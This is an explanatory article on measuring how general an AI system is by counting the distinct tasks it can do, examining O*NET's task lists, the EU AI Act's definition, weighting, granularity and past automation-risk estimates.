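# Counting distinct tasks to measure how general an AI system is

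## What it means to measure generality by counting tasks

The generality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the range of different tasks it can do competently. A system can be excellent at one task without being general, like a program that plays chess better than any human but does nothing else. The most direct way to measure generality is to write a fixed task list, check which tasks the system can do, and count them. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers have all defined general AI in ways that rely on some such count, and counting tasks requires knowing where one ends and the next begins.

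It is often unclear whether two tasks are distinct. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations and the tasks, activities and skills each involves, treats advising on economic policy and recommending economic policies as different tasks. On the database's website, O\*NET OnLine, the page for economists has one entry that begins "Provide advice and consultation on economic relationships" and another that reads "Formulate recommendations, policies, or plans to solve economic problems or to interpret markets". Two more entries are similar. One includes preparing "points of view" for use in formulating economic policy, and the other covers testifying at hearings and presenting recommendations there. An economist who writes a memo urging a finance minister to cut fuel tax has arguably done two of the four tasks at once, perhaps three. Separating advice from recommendations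 is defensible, since an adviser may lay out options and leave the choice to the client, whereas a recommendation picks one. But few people would think a system noticeably more general for managing both.

Some important definitions depend on what counts as a task. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a general-purpose AI model is one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". None of the article's almost seventy other definitions explains what a task is, and lawmakers did not add an explanation when they amended the Act in 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. In *General-purpose AI models*, AKOS's German counterpart, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such models with one that only spots faulty components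 on a production line, but this example settles only the easy cases.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles from the chief executive, Sam Altman, as more concerned with the present. Because "most" refers to a proportion, nobody can apply the Charter's definition without first dividing work into parts and deciding how much each part counts.

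### From a list to a number

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) reviewed the definitions in circulation while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, proposed the simplest one in 2022. The EU would publish an official list of tasks, and a system would be general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of them, for instance ten or more, without substantial modification. Moës offered this as a temporary definition. The proposal's preferred definition replaced the count with a score, and a system would be general-purpose if it got above some percentage on a standardised EU test of generality.

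Uuk and colleagues treated Moës's idea as one of four approaches: quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. Quantity is the number of distinct tasks a system could in principle do. Performance is how well it does them, which matters because a crude autocomplete program could in principle finish a complex report, but badly. Adaptability is how easily a system takes on new tasks. A face recogniser is useless without a picture of a face, while a language model may pick up a new task from a few examples or a plain instruction. Emergence refers to unintended abilities that appear when developers make a model larger. Its weakness as a criterion is that nobody can reliably identify in advance which systems will develop them, and a system that has shown no emergent abilities may still be general.

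Uuk and colleagues suggested that crossing an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches should be enough to make a system general-purpose, though they thought regulators would do best to use all four together. The approaches overlap, because each one refers to "distinct tasks" and so needs a rule for telling tasks apart. Performance is the standard a system must meet before a task is counted, and adaptability and emergence both concern tasks that are missing from the list or from the system's training. Deciding what counts as one task was already a practical problem in 2022. In a survey from that year that Uuk and colleagues cite, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft wording, and another 13% were unsure.

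No official EU list existed, so they named some candidates. One was the set of O\*NET task statements, about 19,500 in the version they used, each describing a piece of work within one occupation. Another was a set of about 300 broader entries from the same database. A third was BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tests for language models. Moës's figure of ten tasks is nearly 5% of BIG-bench but only about 0.05% of the O\*NET statements. O\*NET lists sixteen tasks for economists alone, so if its task statements were the official list, a system that could do ten of those sixteen and nothing else would qualify as general-purpose.

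One way to handle lists that divide work more or less finely is to adjust the number of tasks a system must perform. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, an external study for the European Commission's research service, observe in a footnote that the meanings of "tasks" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator can get the same result from a few broad domains or many specific problem types by changing the threshold to match. This works if a list divides all work equally finely, but no single threshold can correct for a list that splits one profession into sixteen entries and another, just as varied, into five.

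### The formula and its four choices

Written out, the count is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, p_i, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system reaches the pass mark on task } i \\ 0 & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries on the list and $w_i$ is the weight of entry $i$. Setting every weight to 1 gives Moës's raw count, and setting each to $1/N$ gives the share of the list that the system can do. OpenAI's phrase fits the same formula if each weight is a task's share of all economic value, the pass mark is better-than-human performance, and "most" means that $G$ exceeds one half. In the EU wording, "competently" corresponds to the pass mark, "distinct" to some rule against counting the same thing twice, and "wide range" to the level $G$ must reach. The EU wording doesn't mention weights. Calculating $G$ requires four choices.

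Measuring generality by counting tasks starts with a list, and tasks missing from the list don't count. A list based on occupations covers paid work, so it leaves out things like planning a child's summer activities, which parents do every year. The blog Second Thoughts, in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, proposed this as a hard test for AI, with hundreds of constraints to track, from camp dates to friends' schedules. Lists also become outdated. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work done at a computer, is based mainly on the official US occupational classification and O\*NET, but it adds newer kinds of work that those sources lacked or described in too little detail.

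Counting tasks also requires a rule for deciding when two descriptions are the same task. The rule has to address granularity, which is how finely the list divides work, and overlap, which is the degree to which two entries describe the same work or call on the same ability. AI research has no settled theory that supplies such a rule. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) called for a theory that would let researchers split tasks into parts, combine them, and compare similar with dissimilar ones, and concluded that none existed yet.

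More recent work offers working rules instead of a theory. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) presents a tree of activities that places 20,950 O\*NET items under 15,989 "atomic" activities, each typically a verb with an object. For example, the O\*NET item on selecting methods for evaluating data warehouses comes under "Select method". The rule is clear, but going by verb and object alone, choosing a method for testing a data warehouse and choosing one for testing a vaccine would be the same task, even though a person competent at one might be very bad at the other.

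Giving every task equal weight is itself a choice, and an odd one. The sixteen entries for economists are about one in every 1,200 task statements. According to O\*NET OnLine, 17,600 economists were employed in the United States in 2024, which is about one worker in 9,000 if the workforce is roughly 160 million. Equal weights therefore give economists more than seven times the influence on the total that they would have if occupations were weighted by employment. Whether that is wrong depends on the purpose, since employment matters for estimating the effect on the labour market, but there is no particular reason to consider it when measuring the variety of things a system can do.

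The last choice is the pass mark, the score a system needs for a task to count as done. Suppose a list has ten tasks. System A scores 100% on five of them and zero on the rest, while System B scores 55% on all ten. With a pass mark of 50%, A does five tasks and B does ten. With a pass mark of 60%, A still does five but B does none. Averaging the scores instead gives A 50% and B 55%, which hides the difference in range that the count was meant to measure.

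Researchers disagree about how much a measure of generality should depend on the rule for deciding when two tasks are the same. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify AI agents, Morris and colleagues graded generality in 2023 by the minimum performance a system reaches across tasks, compared with human levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this left systems either "narrow" or "general" with nothing in between, and proposed five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. Their scale is closer to a count, and it depends more on the rule for sameness because a list full of near-duplicates would overstate diversity.

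### Two sources of help

O\*NET has a ready-made list of about 19,000 task statements, which its staff compile largely from surveys of people who know each occupation. Above these are three broader layers of work activities: about 2,000 detailed, 332 intermediate and 41 generalized. A government department maintains O\*NET for purposes unrelated to rating AI, so it is neutral in a way that a list from an AI company would not be. However, O\*NET does not settle the opening puzzle. O\*NET Code Connector, a companion site, links the economists' sixteen task statements to fourteen detailed work activities. Two of these are advising others "on business or operational matters" and "on matters of public policy". So the task statements distinguish advising from recommending, while the detailed activities distinguish advice by its subject.

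Economics also offers a way to set the weights in the formula above. In a task-based model, firms produce output by completing a set of tasks, and they assign each task to labour or machines, broadly according to which does it more cheaply. Each task then has a cost share, the part of total production cost, mostly wages, that goes to it. These shares are attractive as weights because they come from what employers actually pay rather than from the preferences of whoever wrote the task list. Labour researchers use the same idea more loosely when they treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks.

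*Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) repeats the common view that AI disrupts work task by task rather than job by job, but adds that this holds only as long as AI remains narrow. That condition matters when tasks are used to measure general AI. If a system can do one task but not a similar one, the two are easy to tell apart, but if it can do both, whether they count as one task or two may depend on how they are worded.

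### Five tests of a principled count

Uuk and colleagues wanted any criterion to be practical, flexible across technologies and future-proof. Burden and colleagues wanted theirs to be easy to apply, hard to circumvent and valid for about two years. Besides these regulatory requirements, a measure of generality must meet others that follow from counting different things. Five tests cover most of the important ones.

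1. Splitting or merging entries leaves the result unchanged. Say a system passes twelve of the economists' sixteen entries, or 75%. Now merge advising and recommending into one. If the system had passed both, its score falls to eleven out of fifteen, or 73%; if it had failed both, the score rises to twelve out of fifteen, or 80%. The system is the same in every case. To avoid this, the weight of a merged entry must equal the sum of the weights of its parts, which is a matter of bookkeeping. The system must also pass the whole exactly when it passes the parts, and that is a fact about the system which no bookkeeping can guarantee. A model may write every section of a report acceptably and still produce a report that contradicts itself.

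2. Duplicates add nothing. "Review documents written by others" is one of the economists' entries, and it could go unaltered into the description of a great many office jobs. A count of different tasks should credit it once. Cost shares pull the other way here, because employers pay for reviewing in every one of those jobs, and weights that follow wages will credit it each time.

3. The developer does not choose the list. A company that wants to advertise a general system will favour entries its system can do, and one that wants to stay outside a regulation will favour entries it cannot. An independent list closes off both. It does not stop a developer from making a system fail on purpose, a danger Uuk and colleagues raise about any numerical threshold.

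4. The result carries over to unlisted tasks. A developer could put ten narrow programs behind one menu, say a translator, a face recogniser, a chess engine and seven others, and score ten on a list that happened to contain those tasks. A language model might also score ten. The difference appears with the eleventh task, which the bundle cannot attempt. Gutierrez and co-authors built this into a definition in 2022 by requiring that the range of tasks include some for which nobody had intentionally and specifically trained the system. For a count to have the same force, its entries must be a fair sample of some larger body of work, and the developer must not have tuned the system to the sample.

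5. Someone can carry it out at reasonable cost. If grading a system on one task statement took a specialist a single hour, grading it on all 19,000 would take one person about nine and a half years of full-time work, for one version of one system. Many statements would need far longer than an hour, "Conduct research on economic issues" among them. A shorter or coarser list is cheaper, but it leaves more work unlisted or hides more variety inside each entry, so savings here tend to come at the expense of the fourth test.

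## How O\*NET's list of tasks is made

O\*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the US government first issued in 1939 to match job seekers with jobs. According to *Summary Brief ONET* (2020), the dictionary defined about 17,500 jobs, and reviewers criticised it in 1980. O\*NET divides work into only about 1,000 occupations. It describes most of their features on common scales, so a careers adviser can compare a nurse with a roofer on physical strength or knowledge of mathematics, but each occupation has its own list of tasks. Federal regulations still cite the dictionary in 23 places, including rules for determining disability, according to O\*NET's (2024) request for permission to continue its surveys.

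### Writing and rating the statements

Analysts write O\*NET's task statements, mainly from online sources because this is quicker and cheaper than asking workers directly. Under O\*NET's procedure, they research an occupation, review and revise its existing statements, and write new ones.

At the next stage, a contractor, RTI International, draws a random sample of businesses likely to employ people in a given occupation and asks a contact at each one to pass questionnaires to randomly chosen workers. Each participant gets the occupation's task list and one of three longer questionnaires about the job in general. When an occupation is too small, new or scattered for this to work, O\*NET gets the data from experts such as supervisors and trainers. Experts had supplied the data for about a quarter of occupations by 2024. O\*NET estimated that this could rise to 40% by February 2027, because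 fewer employers and workers were responding.

Respondents say whether each task is part of their job, rate its importance from 1 to 5, and choose one of seven frequency categories, from once a year or less to hourly or more. A task's relevance is the percentage of respondents who say it is part of their job. Under the criteria in O\*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0. All other tasks are supplemental, so a task that only half of workers do is supplemental even if those workers consider it vital.

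These percentages can depend on few people. For example, O\*NET had 26 experts rate the survey researchers' task of conducting surveys and collecting data. If 18 of 26 experts call a task relevant, its relevance is 69% and it can be core, but if only 17 do, its relevance is 65% and it is supplemental. One person's answer can therefore decide whether a count limited to core tasks includes it. The frequency ratings are also used in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) to estimate how workers divide their time among 12,495 tasks.

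Respondents can also write in tasks that the list lacks. Van Iddekinge, Tsacoumis and Donsbach (2002), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Occupational Task Statements*, recommended a standard way to process these suggestions, and Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System*, evaluated a revised one. O\*NET publishes the accepted suggestions in a separate file of "emerging tasks", each labeled as new or as a revision. For facilities managers, approving payroll is new, while planning, creating and managing budgets is a revision of an older statement about planning, administering and controlling them. So O\*NET already makes the kind of same-or-different decision that a count of tasks needs, but only between old and new statements for one occupation. It does not check whether facilities managers and some other managers have the same budget task.

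### From statements to generalized activities

The detailed work activities began as a separate project. A government careers website needed descriptions more specific than O\*NET's generalized activities but less specific than its tasks, and the state of Oregon had a database of skill statements that came close. According to O\*NET, a small team that included three part-time analysts removed the duplicates, standardised the wording and matched the statements to occupations. *O\*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes a later, thorough update, which was also intended for career exploration.

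A film director's work shows how the levels fit together. One of the director's task statements is "Study and research scripts to determine how they should be directed". It links to the detailed activity "Study scripts to determine project requirements". *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early study of how language models might affect jobs, uses this as its example of a detailed activity. It belongs to the intermediate activity "Study details of artistic productions", which belongs to the generalized activity "Getting Information". The intermediate activity also covers a musician studying a score, and the generalized one also covers a detective questioning a witness.

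In O\*NET's *DWA Reference*, each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and in its *GWAs to IWAs*, each of the 332 intermediate activities belongs to exactly one generalized activity. But a task can link to several detailed activities or, as *GPTs are GPTs* notes, to none. Counting detailed activities would therefore miss some tasks and count others more than once.

### Why papers report different totals

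Papers about AI and work give totals for O\*NET's tasks that differ by thousands. The simplest reason is that O\*NET revises the list. The table shows the number of task statements in several releases, with figures from O\*NET's own pages, *GPTs are GPTs*, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), and *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of which tasks people could hand to AI agents.

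| Release | Year | Task statements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | 2019 | 19,695 | O\*NET |
| 26.2 | 2022 | 19,259 | O\*NET |
| 27.2 | 2023 | 19,265 | *GPTs are GPTs* |
| 28.3 | 2024 | 19,281 | O\*NET |
| 29.2 | 2025 | 18,796 | Shao and colleagues |
| 30.0 | 2025 | 18,797 | O\*NET |
| 30.2 | 2026 | 18,796 | *The Delegation Divide* |
| 31.0 | 2026 | 18,838 | O\*NET |

The number of task statements fell by 485 between releases 28.3 and 29.2, the sharpest recent drop, and O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists a change to task statements beginning with 29.0. Small discrepancies in reported totals can be mistakes. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) reports 18,797 statements for release 30.2, which it dates to 2025. But release 30.2 came out in February 2026, and 18,797 is the total for 30.0, so the paper probably used 30.0.

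Some totals match none of the releases in the table. *Where can AI be used?*, the MIT reorganisation of O\*NET into a tree of activities, includes 20,950 O\*NET tasks. The extra entries could come from an older release or from the separate file of emerging tasks. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), which looks for O\*NET's categories in job advertisements, also gives a total above 20,000. Counts of generalized activities vary too. Dorsey and Oppler, in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), give 23 instead of 41, perhaps because they confused these activities with O\*NET's 23 job families.

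These differences affect a measure of generality less than researchers' choices about which tasks to leave out. A system that can do 9,000 tasks covers 46.7% of the 2023 list and 47.9% of the early 2026 list. *Who Delegates to AI?* dropped every task without a valid importance rating, which left 17,951. Shao and colleagues kept only tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, which left 2,131, about a ninth of the list. A system that could do only those 2,131 tasks might seem completely general when measured on the filtered list but quite narrow when measured on the full one.

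### Why researchers use O\*NET

O\*NET is free to download and covers nearly the whole paid economy, with task statements for 923 occupations. No AI company chose the entries. The ratings provide evidence that people actually do each task, which a list drawn up by AI researchers would lack. O\*NET's occupation codes follow the standard federal classification, so anyone can join it to official data on pay and employment. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this with release 29.0 and the 2023 wage figures to study which occupations could use Microsoft's chatbot.

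Dorsey and Oppler recommended O\*NET as a possible framework for comparing AI with human workers, partly because it describes the same work at several levels of detail. Testing AI on professional exams would be more realistic, but it would take some 160,000 judgements, based on about 160 questions for each of nearly 1,000 occupations. Few of those judgements would carry over from one occupation to another. Broader descriptions need fewer judgements, which carry over better, but they are less realistic. Dorsey and Oppler proposed collecting judgements at every level for a sample of occupations to see whether the broad ones led to the same conclusions as the specific ones. They work at the Human Resources Research Organization, which also does research for the O\*NET programme, so they know the database well but are not outsiders.

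*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies and found that most existing research relies heavily on O\*NET data. Using the same list makes results easier to compare, but studies can also agree because they share the list's gaps.

O\*NET is also less independent of AI than it was. Tomlinson and colleagues think O\*NET was very likely in the training data of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used, because the model knows the database so well. Knowing a task's description is very different from being able to do the task, but developers can see the list and train for it. O\*NET has also begun to use AI to help write the list. For release 29.3, it used AI together with subject experts to identify emerging tasks involving drones in 55 occupations.

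### What the list leaves out or blurs

O\*NET's main users are people choosing careers and the agencies that advise them, so its task statements only have to give a fair idea of what a job involves. They don't have to specify what a worker starts with, what the finished product looks like or how good it must be. Anyone testing an AI system on "Conduct research on economic issues" must supply those details.

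Many statements also combine several pieces of work. The survey researchers' statement about collecting data lists seven methods, including interviews, focus groups and literature reviews. A language model might write a good literature review but be unable to run a focus group in person, and because both are in one statement, they have to be judged together. *Where can AI be used?* also says that it is often hard to tell which part of a compound task matters in a given case.

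O\*NET has task statements for 923 of the 1,016 occupations in the current classification. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, found 47 broad "All Other" categories with no tasks listed when it calculated how much of each occupation consists of different kinds of tasks. The researchers filled some of these gaps with tasks from a related occupation, so "Assemblers and Fabricators, All Other" received the tasks of team assemblers. This is reasonable for estimating how many workers AI might affect, but it doesn't help measure variety, because the unusual jobs grouped under "All Other" are the most likely to involve kinds of work that O\*NET doesn't list.

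O\*NET is slow to update. It adds newly collected survey data once a year, and it reports that the 2024 round renewed the task ratings for 80 occupations. At that rate, renewing all 923 would take more than eleven years. The pace has since improved, with 205 occupations renewed in release 31.0, but the file of emerging tasks still includes one from July 2011, in which geothermal production managers conduct safety training for employees. The sociologist Michael Handel also found the background documentation on the database fragmented, with notable omissions.

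The list describes American jobs, so researchers who use it elsewhere must match US occupations to foreign ones. *The Delegation Divide* matched them to the International Standard Classification of Occupations. One American occupation can match several of the classification's groups, so the 18,796 statements became 30,549 pairs of a task and an occupational group. Each group received between 5 and 860 tasks, and some received identical lists, so the 433 groups had only 403 different sets of tasks. The 30,549 pairs add no variety to the original list, because they repeat some of the American tasks and include none from jobs done only in other countries.

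O\*NET also leaves out some unpaid work. It covers much of what people do at home, because cooks, cleaners and childcare workers do the same things for pay, but it lacks work that people rarely pay anyone to do, such as organising their own family's summer. Dorsey and Oppler suggested adding a separate set of everyday activities, such as dressing and shopping for groceries, which the US Social Security Administration considers when it assesses disability. The official pay data that *GPTs are GPTs* used narrow the coverage further, because they mainly cover employees in the formal economy and leave out most self-employed and undocumented workers.

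O\*NET also cannot list work that does not exist yet. A system that invented a useful kind of work would get no credit for it until people were doing it as a job and someone had described it.

### Other lists, and how economists count new work

ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills, competences, qualifications and occupations, serves a similar purpose to O\*NET. It lists just over 3,000 occupations and almost 14,000 skills, so that employers, job seekers and training providers in different countries can describe work in the same terms. Each skill is something a person can do or know, such as using spreadsheet software, and several occupations can share it. ESCO therefore has less repetition than O\*NET, which gives every occupation its own task list, but it is even harder to decide when a skill counts as done than when a task does.

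BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, is much smaller than O\*NET's list, with just over 200 entries. Researchers contributed the tests and chose many of them because they expected models of the time to fail. The tests range from finding a checkmate in one move to guessing a film from a string of emoji. Unlike O\*NET's task statements, each test has example questions and a scoring method, so anyone can run it and get a number. But the collection wasn't designed as a representative sample of tasks, so the share of tests a model passes shows how well it does on problems that researchers found interesting and difficult when they wrote the tests.

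Economists who study new kinds of work have used a different list, the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. Clerks use its about 30,000 entries to classify people's survey answers about their jobs. Jeffrey Lin compared old and new editions of such lists, including the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and treated the added titles as new work. David Autor and co-authors later extended the approach back to 1940 and found that most Americans now work in specialties introduced since then.

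This method is attractive for measuring generality because, unlike a fixed list, it can capture growth in the range of human work. But a new title is weak evidence of a new task. "Wind turbine technician" and "sommelier" both entered the index in 2010. The technician's work had barely existed a few decades earlier, but people had long been choosing wine for restaurant customers.

*Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares tasks instead of titles. For each statement in a later release of O\*NET, a program finds the most similar statements in an earlier release or in the old dictionary, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the same task in other words. If none does, the model may label the task new only if it plausibly emerged, spread or grew substantially between the two dates. This condition would probably exclude the sommelier. It also makes the number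 of new tasks depend on the model's knowledge of economic history, as well as its judgment of whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

### Epoch AI's list for AI research

A list limited to one field can be much more detailed. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one for AI research and development. Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wants to know how close AI is to automating its own development, which many experts expect to speed up progress greatly. Forecasters have mostly extrapolated available computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and neither measure covers everything that researchers do.

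O\*NET is little help in listing the tasks involved in AI work. Its closest occupation, computer and information research scientists, has fifteen tasks, the first of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch points out, that could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch instead lists over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running systems, for example, has three parts: monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service reliable for users. Epoch decided against organising the list by stages of model development, such as pre-training and post-training, because tasks like writing code for experiments would appear several times.

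Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large parts of the work under close human direction, and 5 means it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch suggests tracking the fraction of tasks automated over time, though it calls the present ratings quite subjective.

The most useful part of the proposal for counting tasks is its rule for dividing them, under which Epoch split a task whenever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. O\*NET has no similarly clear reason for stopping at a particular level of detail. The rule fits Epoch's purpose well, because trends would be hard to read if parts of the same task were automated years apart. It is less convincing as a basis for measuring generality, because the divisions depend on predictions about AI, so the list is no longer independent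 of the systems it measures. Two quite different tasks could remain one entry because AI is likely to master them together, while a single routine could become several entries because one part is hard for AI.

Covering the whole economy in this much detail would also be expensive. Sixty tasks for each of O\*NET's 923 occupations would make about 55,000, nearly three times as many as O\*NET lists now.

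Even a complete list of what AI researchers do might not show how close AI is to replacing them. Epoch gives the example of writing memos to summarise key findings. Human researchers need memos to keep each other informed, but AI systems may have other ways to communicate, so a system that can't write good memos might still automate the research.

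## How the level of detail changes the count

Suppose a task list has four entries and a system passes two of them, so it scores 50%. Someone then splits each of the two passed tasks into five smaller ones. The system passes all ten and still fails the other two tasks, so its score rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, even though the system has not changed.

| Version of the list | Passed | Total | Score |
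|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Each passed task split into five | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| Each failed task split into five | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Every task split into five | 10 | 20 | 50% |

In general, if a system passes $k$ of $n$ tasks and someone splits each passed task into $m$ parts, the score becomes

$$\frac{km}{km + (n-k)}.$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches 100% for any system that passes at least one task. A system that passes only 1% of a list reaches 50% when each task it passes is split into 99, and 99% when each is split into 9,801. Raw counts are even easier to inflate. With no change in its abilities, the system in the table goes from two tasks to ten, the number Moës suggested for the EU's definition.

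Splitting every task into the same number of parts does no harm if the parts of each task pass or fail together. Weighting the tasks also solves the problem if the weights of a task's parts add up to the weight of the original task, as cost shares do, but a plain count gives every entry the same weight.

The level of detail can skew the count even when nobody is cheating, because some kinds of work are described in more detail than others. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports 24,048 unique tasks extracted from 2,818 vacancies for economists. It contrasts this with O\*NET, which by the paper's count lists thirteen tasks for economists (O\*NET's website now shows sixteen). If those 24,048 tasks replaced the sixteen in O\*NET's latest list and every other occupation stayed the same, economists would account for 56% of all the tasks listed for the American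 economy. A system that could do only an economist's job would go from covering less than 0.1% of the list to covering more than half of it.

When tasks are merged into broader entries, somebody has to decide when a system that does part of an entry gets credit for the whole. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks and AI can do six of the ten in each job. AI can then do 60% of the tasks. It can do none of the jobs if credit for a job requires all ten tasks, and all of the jobs if a majority is enough.

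### Why one study found 47% and another 9%

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to estimate how many jobs machines could take over. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, while *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put it at 9%. Both figures are shares of jobs, and Arntz and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate tasks, so the usual explanation that the first study rated occupations and the second rated tasks is only roughly right.

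Frey and Osborne met with machine-learning researchers at Oxford and used O\*NET's task lists and job descriptions to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. According to the reconstruction in *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), the group labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, in some cases after simplifying them. They labelled 37 of the 70 automatable. Frey and Osborne then picked nine job characteristics from O\*NET, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent what they expected to be hardest to automate. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labels and used it to estimate, from the nine characteristics, the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 as high-risk.

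The rule that all of a job's tasks must be automatable is strict, so it should have produced a low figure. Coelli and Borland doubt that the group applied it. They point out that the group labelled accountants and auditors automatable, although the task list for those jobs includes interviewing staff and interpreting how well an organisation is doing. The group seems to have sometimes labelled a whole job automatable because its typical tasks were.

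Arntz and colleagues kept Frey and Osborne's scores but attached them to individual workers, using an OECD survey in which adults report what they do in their jobs. Because the survey records only broad occupational groups, each American worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's occupations and received several possible scores. A regression related these scores to the workers' answers. They then gave more weight to the possible scores closest to the regression's predictions, ran it again, and repeated this until the weights settled. In the end, only 9% of US workers had a predicted score of 70% or above. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

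Their explanation is that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92% chance, but only 4% of them work without either.

Several other things differed between the studies:

- Arntz and colleagues included gender, education, income, industry and firm size in their regression along with tasks. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected that this made a female taxi driver with a PhD safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They went too far in saying that the study did not rely primarily on tasks, since most of its explanatory variables do describe work, but the objection to the others is fair.
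- Frey and Osborne's model was a flexible one that put most occupations near 0 or 1. Arntz and colleagues used a simpler regression, and most of its predictions fell in the middle. Regression predictions usually vary less than the scores they are fitted to, so some workers would have dropped below the 70% line even if everyone in an occupation did identical work.
- Frey and Osborne had scores for 702 occupations, while the survey's groups were much broader.

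In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage tried to isolate the effect of differences between workers in the same occupation. They found that, other things equal, accounting for these differences lowered the US figure from 38% to 9%. By that estimate, about three quarters of the original gap came from describing jobs in more detail. Osborne and Frey think such differences are small, because a cashier's job is much the same everywhere. They also suggest that firms would standardise the work anyway to use a new machine, as farms did for the tractor.

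The count also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. Osborne and Frey quote a later OECD estimate that 14% of jobs across its member countries were at high risk and another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would raise the total to 46%, almost exactly the American figure that the more detailed method was supposed to have corrected.

Osborne later helped collect experts' opinions about individual tasks, which the 2016 study had lacked. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 specialists how far existing technology could automate the five most important tasks in each of several occupations. They received about 4,600 ratings on a scale from 1, not automatable, to 4, completely automatable, and used them to estimate scores for 2,067 of O\*NET's detailed work activities. The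 average was 2.65, and most activities were between mostly automatable and mostly not, so the scores largely lacked Frey and Osborne's sharp division between occupations at low and high risk of automation.

This was still less detailed than it looks, because O\*NET rates skills, knowledge and abilities by occupation, so Duckworth and colleagues had to give every task in an occupation the same ratings. A longer list adds little when the information behind it exists only for broader entries. Their model's predictions were within half a point of the experts' combined score 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for guessing the average every time.

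### Why Microsoft's researchers chose the middle level

Tomlinson and colleagues classified conversations with Microsoft's chatbot using O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities, which they judged specific enough to be informative and general enough to apply across occupations. They rejected the task statements because each one belongs to a single occupation. If a user asks for help editing a letter, filing the conversation under one occupation's editing task would hide that the same help is useful in hundreds of others. The 41 generalized activities are too broad, with categories such as "Getting Information".

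The choice suited Tomlinson and colleagues' purpose, but it left the boundaries between activities unclear. Each conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the chatbot's. When people labelled 195 conversations by hand, their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to the unclear boundaries and say that many cases have no right answer. The language model that did most of the labelling agreed with people slightly less, at 0.40.

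Their threshold also works only at the level of detail they chose. They treat an activity as covered if it accounts for at least 0.05% of the chatbot's use. With 332 activities, an average activity would get 0.3%, so the threshold is a sixth of the average. With almost 19,000 task statements, an average task would get about 0.005%, and the same threshold would be more than nine times the average. Most tasks would fall below it even if people used the chatbot equally for everything. They picked 0.05% so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities covered, which helps in comparing occupations but is of little use for measuring how much AI can do in total.

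### MIT's tree of activities

The most ambitious attempt to find better units is *Where can AI be used?*, in which a team based mainly at MIT restructured O\*NET. The team began with 20,950 O\*NET items. This is more than the number of task statements in recent releases because the items also include the three layers of work activities above the task statements.

A language model broke up the compound items, so "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became acquiring supplies, distributing supplies and storing supplies. Across the whole database, this produced 40,825 verb-object pairs, or about two per item. Of these, 15,989 were distinct, and they became the "atomic" activities.

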